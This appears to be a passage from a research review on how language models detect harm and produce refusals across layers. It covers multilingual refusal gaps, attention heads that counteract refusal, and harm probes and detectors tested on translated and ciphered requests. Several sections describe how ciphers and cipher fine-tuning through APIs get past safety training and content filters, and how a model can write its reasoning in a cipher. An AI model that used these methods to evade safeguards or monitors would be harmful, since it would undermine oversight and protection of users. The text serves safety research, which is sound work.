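The best layer for steering therefore comes before the most language-neutral one. By layer 11, where the languages look most alike, steering towards refusal is already close to losing much of its effect. Anyone who picks a layer for safety training or steering because it is language-neutral could pick one slightly too late.

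These experiments were small. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%, which implies a sample of roughly 45 requests. The comparison of layers probably used fewer. Its result at layer 10 was 80%, compared with 65% in the main experiment at the same strength, and its first four percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth. If Kompella and Mahajan tested 15 requests per layer, layers 5 and 8 differ by a single request. The drop between layers 10 and 14 is too large to dismiss, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

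Other models also respond best to steering in the middle layers. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, COAI Research could detect harm with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the decision to refuse did not settle until about layer 20. Steering worked best in between, at layers 12 to 17. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* computed a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and removed it from one layer at a time. Refusal fell most at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B.

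*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the same separation in three multimodal models. Probes worked best at layers ranging from 29% to 100% of depth, while steering worked best between 48% and 74%. One explanation is that steering needs both a well-formed signal and enough later layers to act on it. A formula based on this idea predicted the best steering layer exactly in one model but missed by nine layers in another, so researchers still have to find it by experiment.

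### Why a single push fades

Kompella and Mahajan also added the harm direction in a single pass through the network and tracked the effect with the logit lens. At layer 10, this raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70, making them about five and a half times as likely. The increase was 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. By layer 18, refusal words were less likely than without the added direction. Adding the direction at several layers prolonged the effect by only a layer or two.

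A push at one layer can fade in this way for reasons unrelated to refusal. When *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a property such as happiness at one layer, the effect disappeared within a few layers, apparently because later layers corrected it. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that hidden states grow exponentially with depth in every model it tested, so a push of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the hidden state at each later layer.

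Kompella and Mahajan go further and conclude that refusal in Sarvam-30B takes shape over many generated tokens, but the single-pass test is weak evidence for this. Even without steering, refusal words had a log-probability of −38.4 at the output, a probability below $10^{-16}$, so the model was practically certain to write something else next. A reasoning model normally starts with its thinking, and modest steering would not make it start with an apology instead. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the deep layers of a reasoning model favour opening words such as "Okay", whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

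In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) provide better evidence. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generated five passages of thinking for each request, and sampled five answers from each passage. Answers to the same request varied much less when the thinking was fixed, so the model's written thinking affects whether it refuses.

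They then looked at requests where the thinking mattered most. In a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of thinking often determined the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually. For models like these, routing includes both the computation inside the layers and the text the model has already written.

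### The last layer pushes both ways

Kompella and Mahajan compared Sarvam-30B's hidden states when it refused and when it answered, at the point in the output where the model gives its verdict. They subtracted the average for answers from the average for refusals. This difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar separation between harm and refusal. The difference also grew with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan think this large late change produces the refusal.

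Part of the growth is probably general, since hidden states grow with depth. The right angle may also come partly from the choice of groups. If most of the requests in both groups were harmful, the harm signal would largely cancel out in the subtraction, as the language signal did in the invented two-language example.

Adding the late refusal direction also steered the model poorly, producing refusals in at most 20% of attempts. Adding the earlier harm direction worked much better, even though the two directions are almost unrelated. The layers in between must therefore convert the harm signal into a different signal for refusal.

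Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to find the components that write the refusal. One splits the final score of a refusal word into the amounts that each part of each layer adds directly. It gave mixed results, with large positive and negative amounts in the last two layers. The other uses gradients to estimate how much the score depends on each part overall, and its results were clearer. The experts in layer 18 pushed towards refusal (+9.5), attention in the same layer pushed against it almost as strongly (−8.9), and every other layer contributed almost nothing.

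Late layers work against refusal in other models too. COAI Research found that the last layer of gpt-oss-20b reverses much of the safety signal from earlier layers. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from reasoning models' hidden states. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the thinking, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A few attention heads, mainly in deeper layers, caused the drop. Switching off as few as 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

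### Different experts for different languages

If Sarvam-30B represents harm similarly in all six languages, something else may explain why refusal is less reliable in some of them. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the languages use different experts near the output. For each language and layer, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. They then compared each Indian language's list with the English one:

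$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{experts on both lists}}{\text{experts on at least one list}}$$

At layer 11, the average overlap between two lists of ten experts was 0.43, the same as for two lists that share six experts out of 14 different ones (6/14). At layer 18 the average was 0.03, slightly below the 0.04 expected by chance. If each language uses separate experts to turn detected harm into a refusal, safety training in English could strengthen the English experts and leave the Tamil ones mostly unchanged.

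This is a plausible cause of the gap, but nobody has tested it directly, and the falling overlap has other possible explanations. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on ordinary text in four models, different languages generally used similar experts in the middle layers and different ones in the first and last layers. Some of the divergence in Sarvam-30B could therefore be unrelated to safety. Kompella and Mahajan reply that experts associated with particular categories of harm still overlapped at about three times the chance level at layer 18, so the collapse seems specific to the distinction between harmful and harmless.

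The late experts may also serve mainly to produce text in particular languages. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) switched off experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were used mostly by a single language. In the late layers, this cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.8% to 72.4% in Bengali and from 54.8% to 20.4% in Swahili. In the middle layers, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in Bengali and about seven in Swahili. In one example, switching off the late experts used mostly by Chinese made the model mix languages.

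Another, simpler possibility is that no expert at layer 18 tracks harm closely, in which case the top-ten lists would be mostly noise and overlap only by chance. Even a reliable list might not identify the experts that can control refusal, because Marbut and colleagues found that router statistics were a poor guide to them.

Sarvam-30B's thinking also counts against the explanation. When a request was in an Indian language, 90–95% of the model's thinking was in Latin script, and by layer 9 the logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". If the model reasons mostly in English, its refusals are less likely to depend on separate Tamil experts.

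A direct test would be to route requests in Indian languages through the late-layer experts associated with English and check whether refusals return. This might have side effects. When Bandarkar and colleagues changed which experts their models used, in order to improve mathematics and medical answers, changes in the middle layers helped slightly and changes in other layers only reduced performance.

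### Refusals recovered and fluency lost

Kompella and Mahajan tried several repairs and measured how each affected fluency using perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The unmodified model had a perplexity of about 15. In the table, 1.00 means no change and 2.00 means perplexity doubled.

| Change to Sarvam-30B | Harmful requests turned from answers into refusals | Perplexity compared with the original |
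|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction at layer 10 throughout the output | 65% | Not measured |
| Halve the output of attention in layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut the output of attention in layer 18 to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the experts in layer 18 | 50%, from six cases | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the shared expert in layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
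| Switch off four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was the best of the repairs whose side effects were measured. It recovered more than half of the missing refusals, raised perplexity by 9%, and made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless requests. Cutting the output further recovered fewer refusals and did much more damage.

Doubling the output of the experts that write the refusal more than doubled perplexity and produced garbled text instead of clear refusals. Tripling the shared expert's output destroyed the model's fluency. Kompella and Mahajan think this happens because large changes in the last layers produce hidden states unlike any the model normally has. Of the two repairs that worked, one strengthened a signal the model already computes, and the other weakened a component that counteracts refusal.

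The edits to individual heads seem harmless but useless, which differs from what Yin, Leong and colleagues found in other reasoning models. This was a weak test, though, because most outputs reached the length limit before the model refused or answered.

The table doesn't show which of the two best repairs is better, because Kompella and Mahajan tested them on different sets of requests and did not measure perplexity for the harm direction. They measured fluency on English Wikipedia text, so the 9% increase is weak evidence of how the repair affects fluency in Hindi or Tamil, the kind of language it is meant for. An AI judge decided which outputs were refusals. It agreed with a simple keyword rule in 38 of 39 sampled cases, but people did not check a large sample.

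### What carried over to Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. They don't give the corresponding rates for Sarvam-30B, the model they studied most closely, so it is hard to judge how large a gap their explanation has to account for in that model.

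The general organisation was similar. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance at the output. Experts in layer 47, the last one, pushed towards refusal (+10.2), and attention in layer 40 pushed against it (−10.2). In both models, a method that counted only direct contributions misrepresented attention's role. In Qwen, it missed almost all of attention's push against refusal.

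Weakening the opposing attention left Qwen's perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan don't report how many refusals this recovered. Strengthening the experts across a band of layers raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59%. Strengthening them further didn't help, and beyond three times the normal output the model stopped producing usable text.

They suggest that Qwen responded less well because it lacks a component like Sarvam-30B's shared expert, which processes every token and could be strengthened cleanly. Their results don't support this, since tripling that expert in Sarvam-30B recovered no refusals and raised perplexity nearly 24-fold. A smaller increase might work better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

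The version of Qwen they tested also doesn't write out its thinking, so its results can confirm that late experts and late attention push in opposite directions, but not that refusal builds up during generation. Among the multilingual results, only those from Sarvam-30B support that second claim, and testing it would require the same experiments on another multilingual reasoning model.

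## Requests in a cipher and what the network can read of them

In Sarvam-30B, steering towards refusal worked best just below the middle of the network and lost most of its effect a few layers later. If other models behave similarly, even a strong harm signal may fail to produce a refusal when it appears late in the network.

Ciphers are a good test of this. A cipher rewrites a text by a fixed rule, and a network has to undo the rule before it can detect harm in the text, which takes up layers. Ciphers got past GPT-4's safety training in 2023, but the success rates don't show whether the model missed the harm or detected it too late. The answer should depend on how well the model can read the cipher:

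| What the model can do | Where a harm signal should appear | What could restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot read the cipher | Nowhere | Nothing inside the network, but the model can't give a useful answer either |
| It works out the meaning late in the network | Only in later layers | Detecting harm in those layers, or having the model decode the request before it answers |
| It learned the cipher in training | In the middle layers, as with a familiar language | Connecting the signal to refusal |

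### How well models read ciphers

Models are poor at breaking ciphers that nobody has explained to them. *Rashid* (2026) tested a model on undoing an unknown cipher and compared its output with the original text using BLEU, which measures overlap from 0 to 100. The model scored below 5, close to random. The original texts were in languages such as Hindi and Polish, which probably made the task harder than decoding English.

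Examples in the prompt help models read a cipher a little. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, gave models 20 worked examples of simple tasks, such as judging whether a product review was positive, with part of the text in cipher. The cipher followed either a consistent rule that a model could learn or no rule. Llama-3.1 8B judged 72.3% of the reviews correctly with the consistent rule and 64.7% without it. Across four models and four tasks, the consistent rule changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +9.5 percentage points, and a much larger Llama model gained no more from it than the small one.

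Familiar ciphers are easier, at least for large models. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked models to write single words in ten well-known ciphers without reasoning first. GPT-5 got 299 of 300 right. Qwen3 8B got 66, Gemma 2 9B 53 and Llama-3.1 8B 20, although some of their wrong answers were off by only a character or two.

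Researchers need access to hidden states to study how a network processes ciphers, so they mostly use small open models, which can barely use ciphers. The largest commercial models use ciphers easily and may process a ciphered request quite differently.

### An attention head that starts the refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn a recognised topic into a refusal, then tested how a cipher affects them. The main experiments used three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The prompts were harmful requests or questions that are politically sensitive in China. Frank paired each with a control prompt that had the same structure but a harmless or less sensitive subject. For example, the control for a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 was the same question about the Berlin Wall.

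One way to find the attention heads responsible for refusal is to measure how much each head directly raises the score of refusal words. In Qwen, this picked out heads near the output. But those heads may only pass on a decision that began earlier in the network, so Frank used two further tests.

Frank used the swap test to look for a head that can start the process. Frank ran the model on a sensitive prompt and on its control, and recorded one head's output each time. Frank then reran the sensitive prompt with that head's output replaced by its output from the control. If the head carries information that leads to refusal, this swap should make the model more likely to give the ordinary answer it gave to the control. The reverse swap puts the head's output from the sensitive prompt into the control, which should make that answer less likely.

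Let $\ell(p)$ measure how unlikely the model finds the ordinary answer after prompt $p$. For a sensitive prompt $s$, its control $c$ and a head $h$, the two results are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

with the top and bottom of each fraction averaged over all the prompts. The arrow means that the head's output comes from the other prompt. Frank calls a head a "gate" if it has a clear effect in both directions and later heads depend on it. Later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal are "amplifiers".

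The knockout test checks whether later heads depend on the gate. Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured how strongly the later heads still pushed towards refusal.

| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 tested |

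These effects are small. Swapping the gate's output in Qwen closes about 1% of the gap between the two prompts. Still, the result is unlikely to be noise, because none of 10,000 random reassignments of the data's signs produced a joint effect as large. Frank ran the swap test on only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so a stronger gate could exist among the others. In a smaller check on 20 pairs of prompts, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for randomly chosen heads at similar depths.

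The heads' attention patterns fit their suggested roles. On politically sensitive prompts, Qwen's gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on controls it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting. The gate comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the sensitivity signal forms. If the gate depends on that signal, the network has to recognise the content by about halfway through its layers.

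However, the word "gate" overstates the head's control, because a model can still refuse plain-text requests without it. When Frank removed the head from Phi, human raters still counted 32 refusals in 33 answers, down from 33. Removing ten heads spread over several layers cut refusals to 8 in 33. In Gemma, removing a whole group of heads lowered refusals only from 30 in 30 to 29. The feed-forward networks also contribute, supplying about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen on varied prompts.

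### What a cipher does to the gate

Frank next taught each model a substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, then gave it a request in that cipher. Frank measured the signal for harm or political sensitivity using a fixed direction computed from plain text.

| Model | Type of prompt | Layer measured | Score in plain text | Score in cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Politically sensitive | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
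| Phi-4-mini | Harmful | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The percentages don't exactly measure how much of the harm signal was lost. In Qwen, control prompts scored 110.5, only about 32 points below the sensitive ones. The cipher lowered the sensitive prompts' score by about 94 points, to less than half that of the control prompts. Most of the score must reflect something that sensitive and control prompts share, perhaps simply that they are readable text.

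Under the cipher, the gate also lost most of its influence on the score along the fixed direction. When Frank repeated the swaps, replacing the gate's output in a sensitive prompt changed that score about 99% less in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen. The models rarely refused the ciphered requests, but they mostly treated them as puzzles to decode, so the lack of refusals did not necessarily mean harmful answers.

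Frank then tested whether the later stages still worked by taking the gate's output from the plain-text version of each ciphered request and inserting it at the last token of the prompt. With this change, Phi refused in 58 of 120 cases, compared with none under the cipher alone. An automated rule identified these refusals, and no human checked them. If the labels are right, the rest of Phi's refusal mechanism often still works under the cipher, but the gate doesn't receive the signal it needs. Adding the English refusal direction had a similar effect in Bashkir and Tajik, where it restored about half of the missing refusals.

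If several components can start a refusal, this result is compatible with the finding that Phi refuses almost as often without its gate. In plain text, the other components can take over when the gate is missing. Under the cipher, none of the components starts a refusal, so restoring one can make a large difference.

In Qwen, inserting the gate's output restored no refusals in 120 cases. Inserting the outputs of groups of up to ten heads restored none either. But there were few refusals to restore. The automated rule found only nine among Qwen's 120 plain-text answers, because Qwen reliably refused questions about Tiananmen Square but answered most of the other political questions in some way. Two human raters found more refusals, 22 and 44, and their disagreement shows how hard it is to classify evasive political answers. The intervention also changed only the last token and left the feed-forward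 networks alone. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen's later stages still work.

### A signal that arrives too late

In Phi, the harm score for ciphered requests stayed close to the harmless level at the gate but rose above that level in layers 24 to 29. This suggests that refusal fails because the network computes the request's meaning too late for the gate to use it.

The structure of the network makes this plausible. Each layer builds only on lower ones, so nothing that layer 24 computes can reach layer 13 directly, even when the network processes later tokens. It can reach layer 13 only if the network writes it out, because the network processes every word it writes from the bottom layer up. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused the disguised weapon request only after it had written out the hidden word.

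A harm signal that appears in the later layers may also be less useful, because the harm and refusal directions move apart there. Chua and colleagues found this pattern in five model families.

Similar failures may occur in ordinary reasoning. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions that need two facts, such as who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". The network usually worked out the first fact (John Lennon) in its early layers and the second (Yoko Ono) in later ones. The researchers suggest that when the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge for the second. To test this, they copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, which gave the network more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

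That figure depends on choosing the best pair of layers for each question after the fact. The timing evidence was also mixed. Llama-3 8B first represented the intermediate answer at layer 11.9 on average when it failed and 8.9 when it succeeded, but Llama-2 13B showed no such delay. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that moving later hidden states down helps because the early layers had recalled the relevant facts too weakly. If so, the move strengthens a weak signal, and its success doesn't prove that the signal came too late.

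For ciphers, the timing explanation has a further problem, because the late signal in Phi may not be recovered meaning. Frank says it could equally come from the formal work of processing a cipher, and leaves the question open. The comparison was with harmless plain-text prompts, so any difference between ciphered and plain text could have raised the score. Comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher would help separate these explanations. Another useful test would be to insert Phi's late hidden states below the gate. If refusals returned, they would depend only on what the network had computed from the ciphered request, whereas Frank's intervention supplied information from the plain-text request.

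These models also probably could not read much of the cipher. Qwen3-8B did badly even on the well-known ciphers that Gross and colleagues tested, and Frank's cipher was new, so the model had to infer it from examples. Fang and colleagues found signs that Llama-3.1 8B was decoding words in its deeper layers, but they call this trend weak. They used the logit lens, which is harder to interpret in early layers, so it could have missed decoding there.

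Frank's results therefore show that the cipher keeps the signal from reaching the gate, but they don't show that the network understands the request later. Even a correct harm signal wouldn't guarantee a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that a model answered 62 of 200 harmful prompts that a probe had flagged partway through the network.

The timing could also differ in larger models. Frank screened nine more models for possible gates but did not run the knockout test on them. In each of four pairs of related models, the best candidate was proportionally deeper in the larger one, at 79% to 99% of its depth. If these heads are gates, a larger model would have more layers to decode a request before reaching its gate.

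### A harm probe and a learned cipher

Fine-tuning can teach a model to read a cipher properly. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether a harm probe still works when requests are written in a different form. They trained probes on the activations of the original Llama-3.1 8B to detect requests related to biological weapons. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on ordinary chat conversations to read and write five unfamiliar ciphers, and applied the probes to these copies without retraining them.

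The researchers tested four probes, which differ in how they combine token scores. The table gives each probe's lowest and highest AUROC across the five ciphers.

| Probe | Before the model learned the cipher | After the model learned the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.0–63.2% | 96.6–98.8% |
| Attention | 57.3–67.2% | 96.5–98.9% |
| SWiM | 61.7–66.2% | 96.5–98.9% |
| SC-TopK (the new probe) | 61.3–64.2% | 97.1–98.9% |

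The new probe scored 99.9% on text with no cipher. Once the model could read a cipher, its hidden activity therefore represented harm in nearly the same way as for ordinary text. This is strong evidence for a shared harm signal, because the probe was not trained on these ciphers and only the model's ability to read them changed between the two columns.

Before fine-tuning, the probes scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even though they read every layer at once and so could have used a harm signal that appeared late. This suggests that the model couldn't read the ciphers, not that it read them too slowly. The scores may be above 50% because harmful and harmless conversations differ in length or in some other way that a cipher leaves visible. Phi could still have worked out more than Llama did, because Frank's prompts included examples of the cipher and these didn't.

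Reading every layer at once doesn't show whether the recovered signal is in the middle layers, near the output or spread throughout. He and colleagues also didn't measure whether the fine-tuned models refused ciphered requests, so their experiment tests recognition but not routing.

The probes' training conversations came from a set of attacks that split up harmful requests or disguised the answers. The training data therefore included obfuscated material, though not these ciphers, so calling it plain text would be slightly misleading.

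In a separate test, He and colleagues trained the new probe only on English conversations. It had an AUROC of 99.9% on English and 99.7% on other languages. Training on all the languages raised the figure for other languages by less than 0.1 percentage points. He and colleagues don't give results for each language, so the overall figure could hide a failure in a rare one.

### Dangerous words and dangerous intentions

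A harm probe can also score well by detecting dangerous vocabulary. Biologists use many of the same terms as people who want to cause harm, and He and colleagues found that earlier probes often raised false alarms because of a few such words. They designed SC-TopK to reduce this problem.

The probe gives every token a score $z_t$ and averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$. An earlier design, SWiM, gave most weight during training to the stretches of text with the highest scores, so one alarming phrase could decide the outcome. SC-TopK instead takes the eight highest averages and averages those:

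$$z_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top } 8} \bar{z}_t$$

The new probe counts a conversation as harmful only if several stretches of it score high. Training also penalises the probe when its scores vary widely within a harmless conversation, which discourages sudden jumps at single words. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe improved detection of harmful ones by about 36% over strong earlier probes.

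He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. For example, most of the probes wrongly flagged a player who wanted advice on a video game about spreading a disease. Long technical discussions between experts were also difficult to classify.

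The new probe on Llama did much better on easy tests than on hard ones. It scored an AUROC of 96.0% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68.3% when both the harmful and harmless conversations were about biology. This version of AUROC counts only thresholds that flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless conversations, the range that matters for a product.

The probe's ordinary AUROC averaged 98.2% across these two test sets but was 99.9% in the cipher experiment before any text was encoded, so the cipher experiment seems to have used relatively easy examples. A model that learns a cipher recovers the dangerous words along with the meaning of the request, and on easy examples the words alone may be enough for the probe to classify the request correctly. Balani and Panda found the same weakness across languages. To show that the probe detects harmful intent through a cipher, researchers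 would need to test it on encoded harmless conversations that use the same vocabulary.

### The layers where a learned cipher becomes readable

Other experiments suggest where in the network a learned cipher is represented. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its thinking in a cipher and its answers in English. They applied the logit lens to see which words the network represented internally. In the later-middle layers, the most likely word was often the English one that the model was about to encode. The method worked best around layer 58 of 80 and poorly at layer 40.

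Gross and colleagues found a similar order in smaller models. When Llama-3.1 8B wrote a word in cipher, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32, and the model converted it to cipher only in the last two layers. Qwen3 8B also converted the word only at the end. These observations come only from prompts that the models answered correctly. The pattern resembles what Wendler and colleagues found for translation.

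Both studies mainly examine how models write in cipher, and reading it may use different layers. Fang and Marks also warn that their fine-tuning may have preserved the model's English representations, because it was brief and used encoded copies of the model's own English reasoning. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might rely much less on English.

The clearest evidence of what a network can read of a ciphered request comes from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which introduces a benchmark called CIFR. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and a customer could use this access to teach the model to answer harmful requests in a cipher. The training data would look harmless or meaningless to an ordinary content filter. In the benchmark's tests, a standard filter caught almost none of the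 ciphered requests.

The researchers built seven such models from Llama-3.1 70B, each with a different cipher, along with other models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes. They trained a linear probe on four of the ciphers, using the last token at layer 32 of 80. It detected 100% of harmful requests in those four and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% in the three it hadn't been trained on. Most middle layers worked about as well as layer 32, while the first and last layers did worse.

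The signal is therefore available about 40% of the way through the network, well before the layer where Fang and Marks could best read the English words. Both findings may be right, because a network can detect harm before it has worked out a reply. Once a model has learned a cipher, the harm signal may appear early enough for the model to refuse. These models still answered because they had been fine-tuned to.

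However, every ciphered request in the benchmark was harmful, so a probe could have detected them all by recognising that the text was encoded. The high accuracy on new ciphers doesn't rule this out, since a network may represent different kinds of encoded text similarly. Gross and colleagues found that Llama's internal representations of ten ciphers clustered together, close to those of some languages with little training text, such as Amharic. When they steered Llama towards one cipher, it sometimes wrote in Swahili, Welsh or Somali instead. A probe that treats unfamiliar text as harmful could therefore raise false alarms for speakers of those languages.

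*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also complicates Frank's use of a single direction. After the researchers removed the direction that best identified harm, a new probe could find another that worked equally well, and this continued for about 100 directions. The network may therefore still represent harm in other ways when the score along one fixed direction is low, as it was in Frank's cipher test.

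The benchmark and He and colleagues got different results on whether a probe needs training examples in cipher. In the benchmark, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly. He and colleagues needed no examples of their ciphers, but their probe read every layer and many tokens, and they had trained it on disguised attacks. Any of these differences could explain their better result. The benchmark's probe may also have improved by learning that encoded text was always harmful, in which case the improvement is little evidence of whether the network represents harm the same way in plain text and in cipher.

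## Harm detectors attached to chosen layers

The probe that He and colleagues built used every layer, and it recognised harmful requests in ciphers it had never been trained on, once the model could read them. If some layers represent all forms of a request alike, a detector attached there might need training examples in only a few of those forms. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea in *OMNIGUARD* and tested it on languages, ciphers, images and speech.

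### The layer where translations agree most

OMNIGuard reads hidden states that a model computes anyway while it processes a prompt. To choose a layer, Verma and colleagues took $N$ English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $l_i$. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a sentence, which gives one vector $E$ per sentence, and computed what they call the U-Score:

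$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos\big(E(e_i), E(l_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos\big(E(e_i), E(l_j)\big)$$

As in Wu and colleagues' earlier test, the score is the similarity of translations minus the similarity of unrelated sentences. The subtraction corrects for layers where all hidden states point in roughly the same direction. A layer where translations have a similarity of 0.90 and unrelated sentences 0.85 scores only 0.05, while a layer with values of 0.60 and 0.10 scores 0.50.

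In Llama-3.3 70B, the score for 53 natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way up. The score for 20 ciphers was much lower, which suggests the model extracted little meaning from them. Verma and colleagues used the same method to choose layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B, based on images and their captions, and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B, based on recordings and their transcripts.

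All three layers are fairly late. The cipher benchmark CIFR found harm easy to detect at layer 32 of 80 in a closely related Llama model, so the layer where translations agree most may not be the first at which harm is detectable. A late layer is less of a problem for a detector than for steering, because a detector, unlike steering, doesn't depend on the layers that follow.

The detector is a small neural network. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and on versions of those prompts in 28 other languages and eight ciphers. They kept 24 languages and 12 ciphers out of training. The held-out ciphers are a weaker test than they seem, because eight are close variants of ciphers in the training data.

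### Comparison with moderation models that read text

Verma and colleagues compared OMNIGuard with moderation models, which are separate language models that read the prompt as text. One of these, PolyGuard, was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, while OMNIGuard was trained on about 103,000, counting each translation separately. The table gives average accuracy across the study's test sets.

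| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (stricter version) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| DuoGuard | 71.4% | 46.3% | 15.8% |

OMNIGuard did best only in low-resource languages. When Verma and colleagues retrained PolyGuard on the same languages and ciphers as OMNIGuard, it scored 75.1% on the held-out ones, compared with OMNIGuard's 81.9%. Text-based detectors can also work in languages they weren't trained on. *CREST* (2025) describes one trained on a single Indian language at a time and tested on 15, and training on Hindi transferred best.

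These accuracies are hard to interpret because most of the test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts. One of the moderation models scored almost 0% on five of the seven translated test sets and about 50% on the other two. A detector that never flags anything would get these scores if the five sets were entirely harmful and the other two half harmless. Accuracy on the five sets would then be the share of harmful prompts caught, and a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. AegisGuard's high score on ciphers could come from flagging anything unfamiliar.

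Four of the test sets clearly include harmless text. PolyGuard beat OMNIGuard by one to three percentage points on all four, even though two include the ciphers, which PolyGuard handles badly. These four sets consist of toxic and ordinary writing, such as online comments, so they don't directly test detection of harmful requests. Still, OMNIGuard's lead comes entirely from tests in which flagging too much does not lower the score.

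Verma and colleagues also measured how well Llama could judge whether a review was positive in each language or cipher. OMNIGuard generally did better where Llama did better, as expected if detection depends on comprehension. But it also caught many harmful prompts in some languages or ciphers where Llama's sentiment judgments were close to chance. Harm may be easier to recognize than sentiment, or the detector may treat unreadable text as harmful. Testing the detector on harmless prompts in the same languages and ciphers would show which explanation is right.

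### Images, speech and program code

OMNIGuard caught an average of 95.4% of harmful combinations of image and text, compared with 88.7% for the best alternative, and averaged 93.1% on speech. Another weakness of the image result is that all 517 harmless training examples came from one dataset, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset and flag everything else.

Verma and colleagues' detector caught only 0.4% of images that showed a harmful request in encoded text. It caught at least 98.8% when the image was rotated or mirrored, or had some words replaced. The underlying model probably couldn't read the encoded text, and they acknowledge that the detector depends on what that model understands.

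The other clear failure was on program code, where a version of OMNIGuard trained only on English was right about 50% of the time on three code formats, no better than guessing. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that, in a smaller Llama model, harmful requests in code produced almost no harm signal before the answer began.

Fewer than five examples of each format raised OMNIGuard's accuracy to nearly 100%. The harmful examples were requests and the harmless ones were online comments, both wrapped in code, so the detector may have learned to tell requests from comments. The improvement therefore does not establish that there was already a harm signal the detector had failed to use.

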